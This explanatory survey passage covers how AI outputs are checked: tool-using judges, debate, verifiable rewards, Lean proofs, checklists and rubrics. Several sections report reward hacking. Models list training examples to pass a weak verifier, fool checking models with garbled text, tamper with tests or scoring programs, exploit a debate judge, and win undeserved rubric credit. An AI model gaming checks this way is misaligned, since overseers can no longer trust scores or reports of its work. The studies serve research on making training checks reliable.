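AI judges can also get help with checking. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave them web search and the ability to run code. A language model first decides which tools suit the two answers being compared. The tools then check each answer separately, and the model uses the results to choose between them. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge decides.

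The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer. The detailed prompt included an instruction for the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two.

| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
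| Competition programming, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On the factual answers, one of which contained planted errors, a better prompt provided most of the search tool's benefit. Non-expert human annotators agreed with the answer key 76.8% of the time, excluding ties.

In programming, judges without tools did worse than random guessing. The correct programs were existing solutions and the wrong ones came from GPT-4, so the judges may have favoured code that resembled their own. Running the programs largely overcame this preference.

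The tools did not always help. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools did better. On another set of mathematics problems, judges with tools did better than that judge. On simple programming tasks, where the best judges were already over 97% accurate, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%, perhaps because running the code introduced new errors. The researchers also read 30 of the tool-using judge's mistakes on general tasks. In nine cases it had picked the wrong tool, and in 18 it would have been wrong with or without a tool.

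These judges are all several generations old, so current ones may need less help with the same tasks. The results on simple programming are a reason to be wary of adding tools to a judge that already does well.

### Two models arguing before a judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one, so each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. Results have been mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the judge answered questions about a text. Short debates did not help judges who lacked full access to the text. In later experiments, debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for one answer. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat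 letting the judge answer alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding evidence. In the fact-checking study, workers who saw full cases for both verdicts did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than workers without help. They had to read at least twice as much text as any other group, and may have ignored it.

Carro and colleagues tested debates about unfamiliar technologies on people, about half of whom started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while a single adviser did not improve it. The study split its 507 participants across five experiments, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain.

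*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic puzzles, with an AI judge that could see the whole problem. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts and lowered the rate at which it accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, so developers could skip the rebuttals and save much of the computation.

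### From assisted labels to a trained model

Most of these studies measured only how accurate the raters or their labels were. Saunders et al., McAleese et al., Jain et al., Xu et al., Findeis et al. and Elasky et al. did not train a reward model on the assisted labels and test the result. McAleese et al. say the ideal test would compare coding models trained with and without critiques for the raters, but it was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, and warned that critics might introduce consistent biases.

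*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer, because it did train reward models on such data. Its guidelines for human annotators covered the use of web search and language models, which the HelpSteer3 rules had forbidden. AI judges labelled more pairs under nearly the same guidelines, and in the final stage some of these judges could search the web. The Skywork V2 model that Malik and colleagues tested on RewardBench 2 is one of the resulting reward models. Its scores reflect labels from both people and AI judges, so we can't tell from them how much web search and language models improved the people's choices.

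Other projects have trained the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 experiment with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, debate training led to less gaming of the reward than ordinary AI feedback did. Neither experiment tested what happens when the labels come from people with assistants.

Raters' average accuracy is not enough to predict what a reward model will learn from their judgements. In the fact-checking study, showing workers the AI's reasoning and verdicts left their average accuracy about the same but changed which sentences they got wrong. Where the AI was mistaken, most judgements made without help were right, so collecting more of them would tend to correct the errors. When workers saw the AI's verdicts, most of their judgements on these sentences were wrong, and a reward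 model trained on them would tend to learn the AI's mistakes.

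## Replacing raters with automatic checks

Persuasive writing can lead raters and AI assistants to misjudge an answer, but it doesn't affect a program that compares the answer with a key, at least when the comparison is simple. Where such a program exists, developers can use its result as the reward, without raters or a reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human raters with a program. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at that prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

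A person still has to do the checking, but only once and in advance. By the earlier estimates, reading a novel and preparing one reliable question about it takes eight hours and costs $160. If the model attempts that question 80 times during training, the preparation costs $2 per attempt, and further attempts add almost nothing to the total cost.

### What a pass certifies

The simplest check compares the model's final answer with a stored one. A match shows that the answer is correct, but the reasoning may still be wrong or unreadable, as it was when OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers to word problems.

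Matching programs also reject many right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but on average the programs recognized only 86% of the right answers, and on the hardest dataset as few as 78%. For example, a program may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Stronger models lost more credit this way, because they solved harder problems whose answers the programs were more likely to misjudge.

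The team then had a small language model recheck the rejected answers, and average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after training rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. A checking model that the researchers trained themselves was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to write answers that this model wrongly accepted. In separate tests, empty characters or garbled text easily fooled checking models that reasoned before giving a verdict, while models that gave only a verdict were much harder to fool.

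Developers may have to accept some of this risk. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based checker matters most when the training problems have answers that are hard to match by rule.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they check the program's behaviour only on those inputs. To see what such tests miss, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them who had written the code. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Their objections ranged from untidy code to changes that did not fix the problem. METR notes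 that the AI agents had only one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, so the result doesn't show the limit of what they can do.

The tests themselves can be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject working code over a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Finding these faults took both AI investigators and five experienced engineers for each suspicious task. The engineers reported tests that check too little in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI investigators. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an audit of an older benchmark in which extra tests exposed 345 code changes that had wrongly passed.

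Having AI agents write the tests doesn't remove the problem. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), the main checks in GPT-5.4's test still passed after the researchers replaced the whole body of a function with a command to return zero. Agents tended to test what the code should do, and rarely tested what it should not do or what should stay unchanged.

### Thirteen million lines that nobody has to read

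Proof checkers leave out much less. Lean, the best known, checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude used it to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group that helped build the project's software, the work took 11 days and produced 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second without a break would need about five months to read it all.

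People still had to establish that the proof made no extra assumptions and that the formal statement expressed the intended theorem. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a program confirmed the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean's check also helped the agents work in parallel, because one agent could build on another's theorem without trusting the agent that proved it. Here Lean checked work in progress, but its result can also serve as a reward in training.

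Epoch AI, a research organization, describes checking a proof in ordinary language as extremely labour-intensive, whereas Lean's verdict can be relied on if the problem has a correct formal statement. For example, if someone formalized Fermat's Last Theorem but forgot to exclude zero, a model could disprove the formal statement with 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Lean would rightly accept the disproof, but it would have no bearing on the real theorem.

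A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is interesting, clearly explained or as strong as it could be. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A proof checker would pass both the original result and the improved one.

### When the check covers only part of the task

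A program, like a hurried rater, can check only part of an answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately simple task in which the model has to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code and join the codes into a 12-digit answer. The program checks only the last two digits, so it accepts every correct answer but also any wrong answer that ends in the correct two digits.

Suppose a model starts with 2% of its answers fully right, 20% right only at the end, and 78% wrong at the end. With τ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of every passing answer by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000. The pass rate rises from 22% to almost 100%, but only 9% of the answers are fully right. Training can't improve the ratio of fully right answers to those right only at the end, because both get the same reward.

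Raters who each check one claim out of ten tend to pick different claims, so adding raters can catch more faults. A program that misses a fault will miss it every time, so running it again doesn't help. But a developer can read the program, find the gap and fix it for all later attempts, which isn't possible with a group of raters.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) measured how models exploit a weak automatic check and tested a stronger one. The researchers gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual checker only confirms that the answer sorts the given trains correctly. Some models passed by listing which trains went east, though such a list can't classify any other train. The stronger check renames the trains and tests the same answer again, so a general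 rule still passes but a list fails because it uses the old names.

Models trained with automatic rewards, including the GPT-5 family, sometimes gave such lists, while GPT-4o and the other models without this training never did. Of the 498 cases, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5-mini gave no such lists at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest.

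These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the team also trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. The gap between how often the model passed and how often it found a rule that survived renaming grew during training with the usual checker, but stayed near zero with the renaming check. The study covers only one kind of puzzle, but it is good evidence that the incomplete check caused the behaviour. Helff and colleagues also cite reports of coding models that interfered with the tests or the scoring program, which more thorough tests would not be enough to stop.

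### Adding checks to a preference score

Most requests can't be settled by a program, but parts of them often can. The reward system that Peng and colleagues built, described earlier for its accuracy on polished errors, adds the results of checks to an ordinary reward model's score:

reward = λ · preference score + w₁ · (factual check) + w₂ · (instruction check)

A language model first decides which checks suit the request. To check facts, it examines only the points on which two answers disagree, which greatly reduces the searching needed. To check instructions such as a word limit, it writes a short program and runs it on the answer. The method sets all the weights to 1.

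In the earlier example, a polished but wrong answer scored 0.24 points higher than the correct one. Adding a factual check that gives the correct answer 1 point and the wrong one 0 would put the correct answer ahead by 0.76. If the check missed the error, the wrong answer would keep its lead.

Peng and colleagues used the system to pick the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt as training pairs for a model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares this with choosing pairs by the preference score alone.

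| How the training pairs were chosen | Trivia questions | Common misconceptions | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 54.8% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Preference score alone | 51.6% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Preference score plus checks | 55.3% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Training on preference alone made the model slightly worse at trivia than it had been at the start, and the checks reversed that.

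The factual check is weaker than it sounds because the language model relied on its own memory by default. It therefore had the same limits as a reward model without access to the source. But when the researchers let the GPT-4o mini version search the web, its accuracy on a test of knowledge fell from 68.2% to 60.7%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) goes further and replaces the preference score with a checklist. A language model turns each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions, and a larger model scores the answer on each one. Where a program can check a question exactly, the system averages the program's result with the larger model's score. Training on these scores improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks. Its score on InFoBench, which measures how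 many of a user's requirements an answer meets, rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with either of two leading reward models did nearly as well there (82.0% and 83.5%) but made the model worse at following exact formatting rules. One of the reward models did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests.

Early in the project, models trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

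### Rubrics, and who does the work behind them

A rubric is a weighted checklist written for a particular question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 items for medical and scientific questions. An essential item counted for 1.0, an important one for 0.7, an optional one for 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall for 0.9. In one version, the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned. In another, which worked better, a model read the rubric and gave the answer a single score.

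Rubric training beat training on a model's direct score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions. (These are relative gains.) A smaller experiment shows where the improvement came from:

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| A model's overall score | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
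| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Just showing the grader a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the total gain. An expert or a stronger model has to supply the right answer for the rubric beforehand. A fairly weak grader then only has to check whether the response contains it. If the reference is wrong, the rubric will reward the error.

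GPT-4o mini graded outputs in both training and the main evaluation, so the policy may have learned to produce what that particular grader rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in models trained against GPT-4o mini. They had three much stronger models judge the rubric items for which GPT-4o mini had just started giving credit. On medical questions, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

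About a third of the undeserved credit went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part item, and another fifth went to answers that were merely on the right topic. People make the same mistakes when they skim.

The better grader left some problems unsolved. The three strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the *untrained* model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they thought the trained answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The researchers offer the plausible explanation that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every false thing it might add. Raters who check sentence by sentence have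 the opposite weakness and miss omissions.

The strong models' overall verdicts could also be wrong, and the team trained each version only once. Still, someone who looked only at the rubric scores would have thought the training had worked.

Developers can also use exact checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which this mixture did better than either kind of reward alone.

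### Do models improve fastest where checking is easy?

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this the verifier's law. Wei considers a task suited to training if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly argues in a post that Willison (2025) quotes that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward.

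Recent progress in mathematics and coding fits the law well. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But if about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of the top score must come from those tasks, so the rise somewhat overstates the models' progress.

Wei also points out that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. As Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence. Popular benchmarks might therefore not show whether progress on advice or long research reports is fast or slow.

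A better study would follow the same work under an easy check and a hard one, and METR's comes close. Scores from the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than scores based on the maintainers' decisions, as the law predicts. But the margin of error is wide, and when METR included only the best models of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and could easily have been due to chance.

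Even if the law holds, skills learned on easily checked tasks might carry over to others. Some results suggest they do. DeepSeek-R1, trained largely with automatic rewards, picked the correct answer in 74.4% of pairs on the knowledge test that Peng and colleagues used, compared with 64.6% for GPT-4o. A polished style also affected its choices much less. The maintainers in METR's study found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Neither comparison isolates the effect of automatic rewards, since the models differ in other ways and their developers may have trained them for these qualities directly.

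Reward-seeking may also carry over to work that people check. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking in o3 grew during training, and a model with that habit could look for answers that a hurried person will accept.

Researchers could settle the question by training one copy of a model only on tasks with reliable automatic checks, then having experts with plenty of time judge its cited reports or medical advice against the original's. None of the studies described here did this.

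People can also make a task easier to check. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of tests can make a slow check fast, and the Fermat project sped up the checking of a proof that would take people months to read. AI's progress on a task therefore depends partly on how much work people put into making the task checkable.

### What developers still leave to human preference

Automatic checks can't determine which of two correct answers has the better tone, or how to balance thoroughness against speed. Developers still collect human comparisons for such questions, although they don't publish the mix behind their latest systems.

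In one recent case, a reward model trained on human comparisons did better than a rubric. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied what an AI agent should do after it has caused damage, for example by installing malicious software. They asked people to explain their choices between recovery plans, and turned the explanations into a rubric with eight qualities, such as speed, comprehensiveness and likelihood of success. They then collected 1,130 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. When people judged the results, agents that chose plans with the reward model beat agents that used the rubric by 45 Elo points, or about 56% of the time.

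The comparisons showed how much each good quality matters in a given situation, which a list of those qualities doesn't show. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, and cared more about being consulted when the situation involved mental health support.

Raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in priorities, which may explain disagreement about speed or consultation. But whether a plan will work is a factual question, and raters had to answer it from a written description without trying the plan. The difficulty of checking could explain some of the disagreement and some of the preference for short, simple plans.

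Raters also still judge advice, forecasts and reports with citations, more because nobody has yet found an easy way to check them than because they are matters of taste.
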